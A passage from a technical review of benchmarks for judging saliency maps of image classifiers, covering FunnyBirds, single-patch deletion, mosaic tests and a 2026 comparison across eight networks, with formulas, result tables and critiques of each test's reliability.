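Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided the replacement problem by rendering their own images. A program builds each cartoon bird from a plain body and five parts, with a choice of 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 6 of wings, 4 of feet and 9 tails. The researchers randomly picked 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as species. Viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary. To remove a beak, the program renders the same scene without it, so the image shows whatever is behind the beak and the tester doesn't have to fill in the removed area.

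A network trained only on complete birds might respond oddly to a bird without a beak. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed random parts from birds in half of the 50,000 training images. An incomplete bird can fit several species, so they counted every species that has the remaining parts as a correct answer.

The measured importance of a part is the fall in the class score when the program removes that part alone. On the map's side, the tester adds up the pixel values inside the part's outline, widened slightly to include its edges. If ρ_n is the rank correlation between these two lists of five numbers for bird n, the correctness score over N birds is

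$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

Suppose removing the tail, wings, beak, eyes and feet lowers the score by 9, 7, 4, 2 and 1, and the map gives these parts 8, 6, 3, 1 and 2. Only the last two are in the wrong order, so ρ is 0.9 and the bird contributes 0.95. Because of the rescaling, a map unrelated to the network gets 0.5, not 0.

Two other scores cover different qualities. Completeness uses only a list of the parts that the map marks as important, meaning those that hold more than a share t of its total value. It combines four checks:

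- whether the marked parts cover a set that is enough to identify the species
- whether the prediction survives when only the marked parts remain
- whether the prediction changes when the marked parts are gone
- whether the map leaves unmarked the parts and background objects that hardly affect the score

The first three make up half of the completeness score and the last makes up the other half, so a map that marks everything scores at most 0.5. The software picks the threshold t that gives the best balance, which a person looking at a heatmap cannot do.

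To test contrastivity, the tester requests maps for two wrong species. Each species shares two parts with the bird, and the two pairs don't overlap. The map for each species should give more importance to the pair that species shares with the bird than to the other pair. Guessing would again score 0.5.

### How the methods ranked

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The table shows the five explanation methods that produce ranked maps for all three standard networks. The overall score is the mean of completeness, correctness and contrastivity, and the table gives its average over the three networks.

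| Method | Overall | Correctness, VGG16 | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Correctness, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Gradient × input | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Integrated Gradients leads overall, mainly because its maps change properly with the class, but RISE and Grad-CAM have higher averages on correctness, the score closest to faithfulness. Even the best correctness score on ResNet-50, 0.59, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18. The methods' correctness scores on that network span 0.06, and retraining it moved the score of Integrated Gradients by 0.02, so their order is uncertain.

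BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, had the highest overall score, 0.90. ProtoPNet, which explains a prediction by pointing to similar patches in training images, had a correctness score of 0.24, so it tended to rank the parts backwards. LIME's overall score of about 0.3 is misleading because the version tested only marks regions as important or not, so the researchers could not compute two of the three scores and entered them as zero. LIME's completeness score, 0.86 to 0.91, was among the better results.

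Developers of new methods still use FunnyBirds. *SIC* (2025) presents a classifier that explains its predictions by similarity to stored examples, and reports a correctness of 0.72 for it, between B-cos (0.69) and BagNet (0.76). *ConEx* (2026) uses the benchmark to test saliency maps built from concepts, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it to test a variant of Integrated Gradients at thresholds from 1% to 50%.

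### A correct answer for one kind of removal

Lei You reran the correctness test for RISE in *DECAF* (August 2026) and matched the published scores to within 0.005 on all three networks, which is good evidence that others can reproduce the results. The paper also shows how much the correct answer depends on the way parts are removed. One of its reference methods removes each part and records the size of the change. The method's ranking has an average correlation of 0.91 with the benchmark's measurements, as expected, because both remove parts the same way. When Lei You covered the parts by inpainting or with background texture instead, the correlation fell to 0.32.

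Some of that fall may have happened because the networks had learned to handle missing parts but not painted-over ones. Even so, a high score on FunnyBirds shows that a map predicts the effect of one particular intervention. A saliency method that performs the same intervention has an advantage, as Shapley values did when they used the same filling as the test.

Hesse and colleagues also acknowledge that their cartoon birds do not represent all the difficulties of natural images. Each bird has five separate parts with known outlines, and a network trained on such birds may work quite differently from one trained on photographs.

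### Deleting one patch from a real photograph

The same three researchers then adapted the approach to ImageNet. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divide each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and delete one of the 16 patches at a time, replacing it with zeros after normalisation, which amounts to the mean colour. For photograph n, let d_n be the list of the 16 falls in the class score and a_n the list of the map's totals in the same patches. The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is the average rank correlation r between them:

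$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r(a_n, d_n)$$

The tester first trains the network for another 30 epochs on ImageNet, with one random patch missing from half of the images, so that an image with one grey patch is no longer out-of-distribution. Unlike ROAR, which retrains for each saliency method, this test needs only one retrained network for all methods, which takes about seven hours for a ResNet-50. The mask also cannot reveal the class, because the tester deletes every patch in turn, whatever the photograph shows. The mutual information between class and mask, written I(C; M) in the ROAD paper, is therefore zero.

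The altered network still differs from the original. Its accuracy on intact photographs hardly changed, from 76.1% to 76.9%, but its accuracy with the most damaging patch deleted from each photograph rose from 41.9% to 54.0%. The two networks' probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The map therefore describes a network that is similar to the one a user would have downloaded, but not identical. BagNet changed more, with accuracy rising by more than four points.

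Hesse and colleagues tested 23 methods, counting variants. The table compares some of the methods' ResNet-50 scores with their scores on two other tests from the paper. One test makes the same single deletions on the original network, and the other is a conventional removal test that deletes more and more of the image. Higher scores are better in all three columns.

| Method | IDSDS | Single deletion, original network | Incremental deletion |
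|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random-noise reference | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Gradient | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.395 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

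Training on missing patches moved Grad-CAM from first place to second. The two single-deletion tests otherwise agree well, with a rank correlation of 0.89. IDSDS and incremental deletion agree much less, with a correlation of about 0.37 across the 19 methods for which the paper gives both scores. SmoothGrad-Squared, one of the two best variants in ROAR, does worse here than the plain gradient.

The replacement value mattered much less than in the tests of the previous section. Hesse and colleagues repeated the training and the test with random noise and with a blurred copy, and the rankings correlated with the original at 0.99 and 0.96. A network apparently becomes less sensitive to a replacement value once it has seen it in training. Integrated Gradients also did better with a reference of random noise than with zeros, even though the test used zeros, so its better result did not come from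 matching the test's replacement value.

### Why the sign matters so much

Using absolute values lowered the IDSDS scores of the better methods. Integrated Gradients fell from 0.255 to 0.125 with its noise reference and from 0.196 to 0.111 with zeros. Weaker methods improved slightly. Gradient × input rose from 0.070 to 0.103, and the SmoothGrad versions of both methods also scored higher. Incremental deletion had favoured absolute values, but Hesse and colleagues found that this changed for several methods when they recomputed the map after every deletion. They suggest that signed values describe small changes to an image well, while absolute values are more informative once most of the image has been removed.

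You's results show how much the signs can matter. One reference ranks patches by the size of the effect that IDSDS measures, ignoring whether the class score rose or fell. It would score 1 if it included the signs, but without them it scores 0.67 on VGG-16, 0.38 on ResNet-50 and 0.06 on ViT-B/16. Deleting a patch must therefore raise the class score quite often on the transformer. A method such as Grad-CAM, which sets negative totals to zero, cannot represent these increases, however well it finds the object.

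DECAF deletes a patch and compares the class scores with and without it while the rest of the image gradually appears. With nine stages, it averaged 0.379 over three networks, ahead of DeepLIFT at 0.341. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by deleting many combinations of patches, reached 0.447. The paper lists KernelSHAP separately because it uses the benchmark's own deletions, but notes elsewhere that DECAF's final stage uses them too, so the same caution applies to DECAF's lead over DeepLIFT.

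### Comparing networks

Rieger and Hansen's comparison of networks with IROF ran into the problem that a random ranking scored higher on some networks than on others. IDSDS avoids this, because a random ranking averages zero on every network. Hesse and colleagues used it to study how a network's design affects its saliency maps, and found these patterns for most methods:

- Scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and also when layers became wider.
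- VGG-16 had higher scores than ResNet-50, and ViT-B/16 had lower ones.
- Removing batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, raised the scores. Removing the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, raised most of them further.
- Maps computed from the class score did better than maps computed from the softmax probability.

The networks with built-in explanations scored highest, at 0.314 for B-cos and 0.797 for BagNet. More accurate networks tended to score lower, which the researchers take as support for a trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

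Differences between the networks may also explain these results. BagNet adds up evidence from squares of 33 × 33 pixels, so deleting a patch removes little more than that patch's own contribution, and a map of the contributions is bound to predict the effect well. In a network that combines distant parts of the image, the effect of deleting one patch depends on the others. An accurate network may also recognise the object from what remains, in which case the 16 falls are small and their order is partly noise. A low IDSDS can then mean that no list of 16 separate values describes the network well, and changing the saliency method would not help much.

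In the extreme case of the two goldfish photograph, deleting either fish leaves the probability at 0.9, so the measured importance of both is zero, and a map that highlights them gets no credit. Hesse and colleagues accept that their score ignores combinations of patches, and argue that every explanation has to simplify somewhere. Incremental deletion, by contrast, would eventually remove both fish. The grid is also coarse. With 64 patches, the ranking stayed similar (a correlation of 0.90), but most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

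### Mosaics of several photographs

Mosaic tests delete nothing. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, tile four photographs into a 2 × 2 square, two of them from a target class such as "cat" and two from other classes. They compute a map for the target class and measure how much of it falls on the right tiles:

$$\text{Focus} = \frac{R_1 + R_2}{R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + R_4}$$

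Here R_1 and R_2 are the sums of the positive values on the two target tiles, and R_3 and R_4 are the sums on the others. A map that ignores the class gets a score of about 0.5. Each tile keeps its original pixels and size, so only the borders between tiles are unusual. The image also has no central object that would favour a coarse map. Tests that use object outlines can favour such maps, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found that a Grad-CAM peak easily lands on a large object.

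The score passes a randomisation check that some convincing maps fail. Grad-CAM averaged 0.94 for a network trained to tell cats from dogs, and 0.49 when the weights were random. Randomising the top layer alone lowered the score to about 0.5. The table gives the averages over 10,000 ImageNet mosaics.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| LRP | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
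| Grad-CAM++ | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Arias-Duart and colleagues call Integrated Gradients nearly random, although it does well on FunnyBirds and IDSDS. The treatment of negative values probably explains much of this disagreement. Suppose the positive values sum to 100 on the target tiles and 90 on the other tiles, while the negative values sum to −90 and −100. Focus discards the negative values and gives 100/190, or 0.53, which is close to chance. FunnyBirds and IDSDS use signed totals, which here are +10 for the target tiles and −10 for the others, so the target tiles correctly rank higher.

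Comparisons between methods also depend on which layers each method explains. Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, where the features correspond to whole objects, while Integrated Gradients traces the output back to the pixels. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) compared methods at the same layer and found that some of the apparent differences almost entirely disappeared.

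### When the other tiles matter

Focus assumes that the evidence for a class lies mostly in photographs of that class. If the network uses evidence from elsewhere in the mosaic, a faithful map will lose points. In one of Rao and colleagues' mosaics, which contained two breeds of dog, the second dog influenced the score for the first breed.

DiFull removes the need to assume that other tiles don't affect a class's output. The network processes each tile separately and gives each its own classification output, so any importance a saliency map assigns to the other tiles is wrong. The test also places the same class in two opposite corners, which exposes methods that highlight everything typical of a class whether or not the output depends on it. Grad-CAM, for example, highlighted a butterfly that could not affect the output. The drawback is again that the network must be altered, since an ordinary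 classifier pools evidence from the whole image.

Arias-Duart and colleagues made use of the same weakness by looking for pairs of classes with low Focus scores and inspecting the mosaics. In one mosaic, the map for "peacock" put some of its value on the round scale on an iguana's cheek, which resembles the eye-shaped spot on a peacock's feather. This is plausible evidence of a shortcut in the network, but a person has to inspect the mosaic because the score alone cannot show whether the network or the map is at fault.

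### How reliable the mosaic scores are

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) extends the test to negative values. Positive values count as true positives on target tiles and false positives on other tiles, while negative values count as false negatives on target tiles and true negatives on other tiles. Focus then becomes precision, and testers can also compute measures such as specificity, the share of all value on the other tiles that is negative.

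The next step uses a method from psychological testing, as Tomsett and colleagues had proposed. Each mosaic produces a ranking of the saliency methods, and Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely the rankings agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For precision on a ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 when the mosaics combined cats with sports cars, 0.71 on mixed ImageNet classes, and 0.25 for two similar breeds of mountain dog. On VGG11, the values were 0.56, 0.56 and 0.14, in the same order.

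A measure can agree across mosaics without being valid. On the mountain dog mosaics, specificity had an alpha of 0.96, although no method could separate the breeds. It seems to have reflected a fixed tendency of each method. B-cos, for instance, gives hardly any negative values, so its specificity is close to zero on every mosaic, while its precision is high. Fresz and colleagues found no method that did well on all measures. The ranking also changed with the network. LIME had the best average precision on ResNet50 but the fifth-best on VGG11.

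The reported accuracy raises some doubt about how familiar mosaics are to a network. On the cat and car mosaics, the ResNet50's top prediction was one of the two classes only 44.5% of the time. Many of the misses may be predictions of other kinds of cat and car in ImageNet, but a mosaic of four tiles is still unlike a normal photograph.

Fresz and colleagues also point out that a map highlighting a single pixel on a target tile gets a perfect score but gives the user almost no information. Mosaic tests are now available in Quantus, and researchers often combine them with removal tests. *DAVE* (2026), for example, tests maps for vision transformers on mosaics in which each class appears only once, and then removes pixels from ordinary photographs, starting with the least relevant.

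## A 2026 comparison of saliency methods across eight networks

Researchers have run most of these tests on convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, but many newer image classifiers are transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, posted in August 2026, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues compared 13 saliency methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 photographs and settings for each. On their main measure, methods that did well on one kind of network often did not do well on others, although two closely related methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, caused much of the disagreement.

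### The networks and the methods

The eight networks differ mainly in how they combine information from distant parts of an image. ResNet-50 is convolutional and works outwards from neighbouring pixels. In ViT-B/16, the standard transformer, every patch can attend to every other patch. Swin-B restricts attention to small windows, PVT-v2 compresses the patches being attended to, and MaxViT-S combines attention within local blocks with attention over a sparse grid across the whole image. MobileViT-v2 mixes convolutions with transformer layers. EfficientViT-B1 and B2 use linear attention, which omits the usual softmax and needs less computation.

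Eleven of the methods ran on all eight networks. They include GradientSHAP (another name for Expected Gradients) and Grad-CAM++, which replaces Grad-CAM's simple averages with weights based on higher-order derivatives. The other two, attention rollout and AttnLRP, ran only on ViT-B/16. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers and needs a special token that the other networks lack. AttnLRP adapts LRP to transformers, but its software has no rules for the newer kinds of attention.

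Each map explains the class that the network predicted. Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every pixel and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1.

### What the benchmark measures

Faithfulness Correlation comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. The tester replaces a random set of pixels S, records how far the network's output falls, and repeats this with other random sets of the same size. If a_i is the map's value for pixel i and x_S is the altered image, the score is the correlation

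$$\text{FC} = \operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} a_i,\; f(x) - f(x_S)\Big)$$

Suppose a map's values add up to 5, 3 and 1 in three sets of pixels, and removing each set lowers the output by 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02 respectively. The drops are proportional to the totals, so the score is 1. If the drops were in the opposite order, the score would be −1. The 2026 benchmark draws 20 sets of 224 pixels for each photograph.

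The Faithfulness Estimate, from *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), also correlates a map's values with drops in the network's output. Here the tester works through the image 448 pixels at a time.

Shanklin and colleagues describe such tests by three choices: which altered images to compare, which response counts in the map's favour, and how to combine the results. Faithfulness Correlation differs from deletion in all three. It removes random pixels instead of the top-ranked ones, scores a map higher when the network's output falls in proportion to the map's values, and reports a correlation instead of an area.

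Two other measures compare the map with the object. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Pointing Game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel lies on the object. The 2026 version counts a hit anywhere in the smallest upright rectangle around the object. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the energy version, which measures the share of the map's total value that falls on the object. That paper used rectangles but suggested that exact outlines would be better, and the 2026 benchmark uses outlines for this measure.

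Max-Sensitivity measures the largest change in a map when the tester slightly alters the photograph, here in three random ways. Low scores mean stable maps. Sparseness, from *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018), is the Gini index of the map's absolute pixel values, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every pixel has the same value and approaches 1 if a few pixels hold nearly all of the total. The benchmark also records the computing time per map.

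### Scores on the Pointing Game

The table gives the share of hits for the 11 methods that run on every network. A random point scores 0.61.

| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientViT-B1 | EfficientViT-B2 | MobileViT-v2 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | MaxViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
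| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
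| RISE | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Gradient × input | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Grad-CAM is first or joint first on five networks, fifth on PVT-v2, tenth on EfficientViT-B1 and last on EfficientViT-B2, where it does worse than a random point. SmoothGrad has the best average rank, 2.94, and never ranks below joint fourth. On this measure, SmoothGrad is the better choice when the network isn't known in advance, although the paper recommends Grad-CAM as the default for transformers without linear attention.

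Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure to the way linear attention spreads information. The last layer of EfficientViT still has a 7 × 7 grid, but on 20 test images its signal was much more evenly spread than Swin-B's. Grad-CAM assigns each cell's importance only to the part of the photograph beneath it. If a corner cell holds information about an object in the centre, Grad-CAM may correctly identify the cell as important and still highlight the wrong pixels.

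### How far the rankings transfer

Nishankar and colleagues computed the rank correlation between every pair of networks. The average is 0.35, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.48, so the ranking on one network only weakly predicts the ranking on another. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 is only 0.17.

These figures depend heavily on the two CAM methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Without them, the scores in the table give an average correlation of 0.60. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rises to 0.87, so the other nine methods keep nearly the same order on these two very different networks. A more accurate summary would be that the CAM methods transfer badly and the rest transfer moderately well.

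In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested 17 saliency methods with 20 measures, including deletion, IROF and ROAD, on photographs, 3D scans and point clouds. They concluded that rankings usually carry over between networks, with CAM methods and LRP as the exceptions. They did not measure whether maps highlight the object, and none of their three networks for photographs (ResNet50, EfficientNet-b0 and the transformer DeiT) used linear attention. The 2026 comparison reached the opposite overall conclusion, but both studies indicate that a good Grad-CAM result on one network is weak evidence about another.

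### Perfect scores and exact outlines

A random point does so well because the rectangles cover 59% of the photograph on average. Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem in 2016. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on one of their two collections, slightly better than LRP's 68.1% on one of the networks. They called the game trivial for photographs with one large object, and reported results for a harder subset, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the picture and there is another kind of object. On that subset, the centre scored 42.6%. Wang and colleagues left out photographs in which the object fills more than half the image. The 2026 benchmark has neither safeguard, and it does not report a score for the centre point, which would be a stronger control than a random one.

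The energy version with exact outlines is harder to score well on. A map with equal values everywhere would score 0.18, the average share of the image that the objects cover. Nishankar and colleagues computed this version only for gradient and CAM methods.

| Network | Grad-CAM, rectangle | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
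| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fall to between 0.51 and 0.60. The paper treats this as proof that the rectangle greatly overstated Grad-CAM's success, and calls its lead largely an artefact. But the scoring method changed as well as the target. The rectangle column counts photographs in which the highest pixel is a hit, while the outline column adds up the whole map, so a method's maps could peak on the object every time and still score 0.51. Scoring the peak against the exact outline would separate the two effects. Among the six methods tested, Grad-CAM is still first or joint first on the same five networks.

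The energy score also depends on the scale of a map's values. If a map's only nonzero values are 3 at a pixel on the object and 1 at a pixel outside it, three quarters of the total lies on the object. Squaring both values raises that share to nine tenths but leaves the order of the pixels unchanged, so a deletion test would give the same result. This may explain part of VarGrad's lead over SmoothGrad (0.58 against 0.46 on ResNet-50), because VarGrad computes a variance and so works in squared units.

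### Why landing on the object does not show faithfulness

A network may rely on the surroundings as well as the object, as with the butterfly on its leaf, so a map that highlights the object is not necessarily faithful. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer. The centre point is an extreme case, since it falls on the object in most photographs of one collection but uses no information about the network.

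Two examples from Zhang and colleagues show the opposite difficulty. For the word "father", their map mostly highlighted a child, and they concluded that the network associates fathers with the presence of children. For a picture with a sink and a tap, they counted the map as a failure because it highlighted the tap, although they gave a similar explanation, that the two objects often appear together in the training pictures. The Pointing Game would count both maps as misses, but both were faithful if the network really relied on the child and the tap.

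A low score is therefore as ambiguous as in the mosaic tests. When Grad-CAM misses the object on EfficientViT, the method is the likely cause, because most other methods find the object on the same network. But when nearly every method scores poorly, as on MaxViT-S, the network may be using the background, or the maps may be bad.

The MaxViT-S results also show that the score has little to do with the benchmark's own measures of faithfulness. Grad-CAM hits the object every time on this network but has a Faithfulness Estimate of −0.093. The plain gradient does slightly worse than a random point, yet its estimate of 0.307 is the highest in the table.

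### Why Faithfulness Correlation could not separate the methods

All Faithfulness Correlation scores lie between −0.072 and 0.085. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the 11 methods on each network and applied a Friedman test, which checks whether some methods tend to rank higher than others across the networks. The p-value was 0.57, so the data are compatible with no consistent difference between the methods.

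The settings explain much of this. The 224 pixels in each set are scattered and make up less than half a percent of the photograph, so removing them takes little away. With only 20 sets, the correlation would vary by about 0.23 from image to image by chance alone, even if its true value were zero, and the observed variation was typically 0.234. Bhatt and colleagues had warned that sampling only some of the possible sets could give an inaccurate estimate.

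Taking absolute values makes the task even harder, because the map can no longer predict a rise in the output. The same step roughly halved Integrated Gradients' score in Hesse and colleagues' single-deletion benchmark.

The result does not show that the methods are equally faithful, because a Friedman test also finds no significant difference when methods differ on every network but rank in a different order each time. Larger patches or more draws might also separate them. The Faithfulness Estimate came closer to significance, with a p-value of 0.011 that rose to 0.055 after correction for testing five measures. Nishankar and colleagues reasonably call that inconclusive.

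The methods differed consistently on the other three measures. But because the comparison covered only eight networks, two methods had to differ by at least 5.34 places in average rank for the follow-up test to show a significant difference. On the Pointing Game, SmoothGrad was reliably better than only two methods, the plain gradient and gradient times input. Grad-CAM's average rank of 4.06 was too close to SmoothGrad's for the difference to be significant.

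### Stability, sparseness and time

Attention rollout was by far the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a Max-Sensitivity of 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat and hit the object only 64% of the time. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), which introduced the measure, cautioned that reducing sensitivity can push a method towards a "vacuous constant explanation", which is perfectly stable because it never changes.

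A flat map can still score well on removal tests. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), attention rollout on a small transformer had a deletion score (lower is better) less than half that of either family of convolutional networks, although average stability was similar. Rollout cannot run on a convolutional network, so this comparison changes both the network and the method.

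The most striking failure was Grad-CAM++, whose Max-Sensitivity was 0.19 on ResNet-50 but 17.18 on ViT-B/16. Its weights have the form A/(2A + B), where A is a second derivative and B is a sum of third-derivative terms. When 2A and B nearly cancel, a small change in B can change the weight greatly. If A is 1, changing B from −1.9 to −1.99 raises the weight from 10 to 100. Nishankar and colleagues argue that attention across the whole image makes such near-cancellations more likely. Grad-CAM++ was stable on Swin-B and PVT-v2, which fits this account, but they did not measure the denominators.

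A few images dominate these averages. In a rerun on 100 photographs, the median for Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 was 2.0, the mean 18.1 and the worst case 523. Plain Grad-CAM averaged 0.27 in this rerun but 1.94 in the main experiment, because the two used different software and different layers. That gap is larger than most differences between methods.

RISE had the best average rank for stability, reliably ahead of LIME and GradientSHAP. This appears to conflict with Klein and colleagues' finding that Expected Gradients was among the best methods for both faithfulness and robustness. However, their robustness ranking combined six measures, and on Max-Sensitivity alone Expected Gradients ranked only seventh of 17 for photographs.

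LIME produced the sparsest maps and RISE the most diffuse. Nishankar and colleagues advise against reading this as a quality ranking, because LIME assigns one value to a whole patch, and coarseness alone can make a map look more concentrated.

The average time per map was 21 to 40 milliseconds for most gradient and CAM methods, 0.48 seconds for Integrated Gradients, 0.67 for RISE, 1.5 for LIME and 11 for occlusion. The order among the fast methods means little, because SmoothGrad was recorded as faster than the plain gradient (20.9 milliseconds against 31.9) even though it averages several gradients.

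### Doubts about the numbers

The paper states that every score is an average over 1,000 photographs, but some of the figures look like averages over 50. All 33 Pointing Game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02. Any Pointing Game score averaged over 50 photographs is a multiple of 0.02, but about half of the rounded scores should end in an odd digit if 1,000 were used. The Faithfulness Correlation scores also suggest 50 photographs. They are typically 0.03 from zero, which is what chance would produce with 50 photographs, compared with about 0.007 with 1,000.

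If the sample was that small, the scores of nine of the 11 methods on MobileViT-v2 differ by at most two photographs, and their order is mostly noise. Such noise lowers the correlation between networks, so rankings may transfer better than the figure of 0.35 suggests. GradientSHAP's figures also need checking. Its stability and sparseness scores on all seven networks other than ResNet-50 have a zero in the third decimal place, unlike those of any other method. Nishankar and colleagues plan to release the raw results, which should settle both questions, when a journal accepts the paper.

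They acknowledge several other limits. They used one random seed and reduced the number of draws for Faithfulness Correlation from the usual 100 to 20 to save computation. The networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so differences between architectures may be partly due to size. The networks are also public pretrained models, whose training may have differed.

The benchmark does not include deletion or insertion curves, ROAD or IROF, which is its most important gap for judging faithfulness. IROF's ranking of methods had already varied across five older networks, and this study does not show whether the ranking would be more consistent across the newer ones.

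## How the tests compare in cost and in their rankings

The comparison of eight networks did not include deletion, insertion, ROAD or IROF, so it cannot show whether these tests agree with one another. The table lists these four tests with region perturbation, ROAR and the single-deletion score, and gives the settings from the original papers.

| Test | Unit removed | Order | Replacement value | Retraining | Cost | Verdict on the methods |
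|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region perturbation | 9 × 9 squares | MoRF | random colours | none | about 1,000 passes per image | LRP ahead of the gradient |
| Deletion | pixels | MoRF | constant colour | none | about 200 passes per image | RISE, then LIME, then Grad-CAM |
| Insertion | pixels | most relevant restored first | blurred copy | none | about 200 passes per image | RISE, then LIME, then Grad-CAM |
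| ROAR | pixels | MoRF | mean colour | 25 networks per method | about 30 days on eight GPUs | gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients worse than random |
| IROF | 300 segments | MoRF | mean colour | none | about 300 passes per image | Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ahead of Integrated Gradients and the gradient |
| ROAD | pixels | both | noisy average of neighbours | none | 33 seconds on CIFAR-10 (ROAR: 65 minutes) | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad ahead of Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad |
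| Single deletion | one of 16 patches | each patch alone | mean colour | one network for all methods | 7 hours of training, then 17 passes per image | Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM ahead of the gradient; SmoothGrad makes Integrated Gradients worse |

Retraining accounts for nearly all of the difference in computation between IROF and ROAR. IROF takes about 300,000 passes through a network to test one saliency method on 1,000 photographs. ROAR trains 25 networks. If each trains for 90 epochs, a common schedule, on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, together they process about 2.9 billion images, almost 10,000 times as many as IROF.

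When a test doesn't retrain the model, computing the saliency maps can take more computation than the test itself. RISE used 8,000 forward passes to compute one map for a ResNet-50, while the deletion test takes about 225 to score it. ROAR retrains the model and also requires a map for every training photograph, which would take another 10 billion passes with RISE.

The results in the last column can't be merged into one ranking, because the original papers tested different methods on different networks. Some form of SmoothGrad appears in four of the seven rows, and its results conflict more than any other method's.

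### Why SmoothGrad passes one test and fails another

In Rieger and Hansen's IROF results on ImageNet, SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient on all five networks and beat a random order by 12 to 25 points. In ROAR, however, deleting the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest generally reduced accuracy less than deleting random ones.

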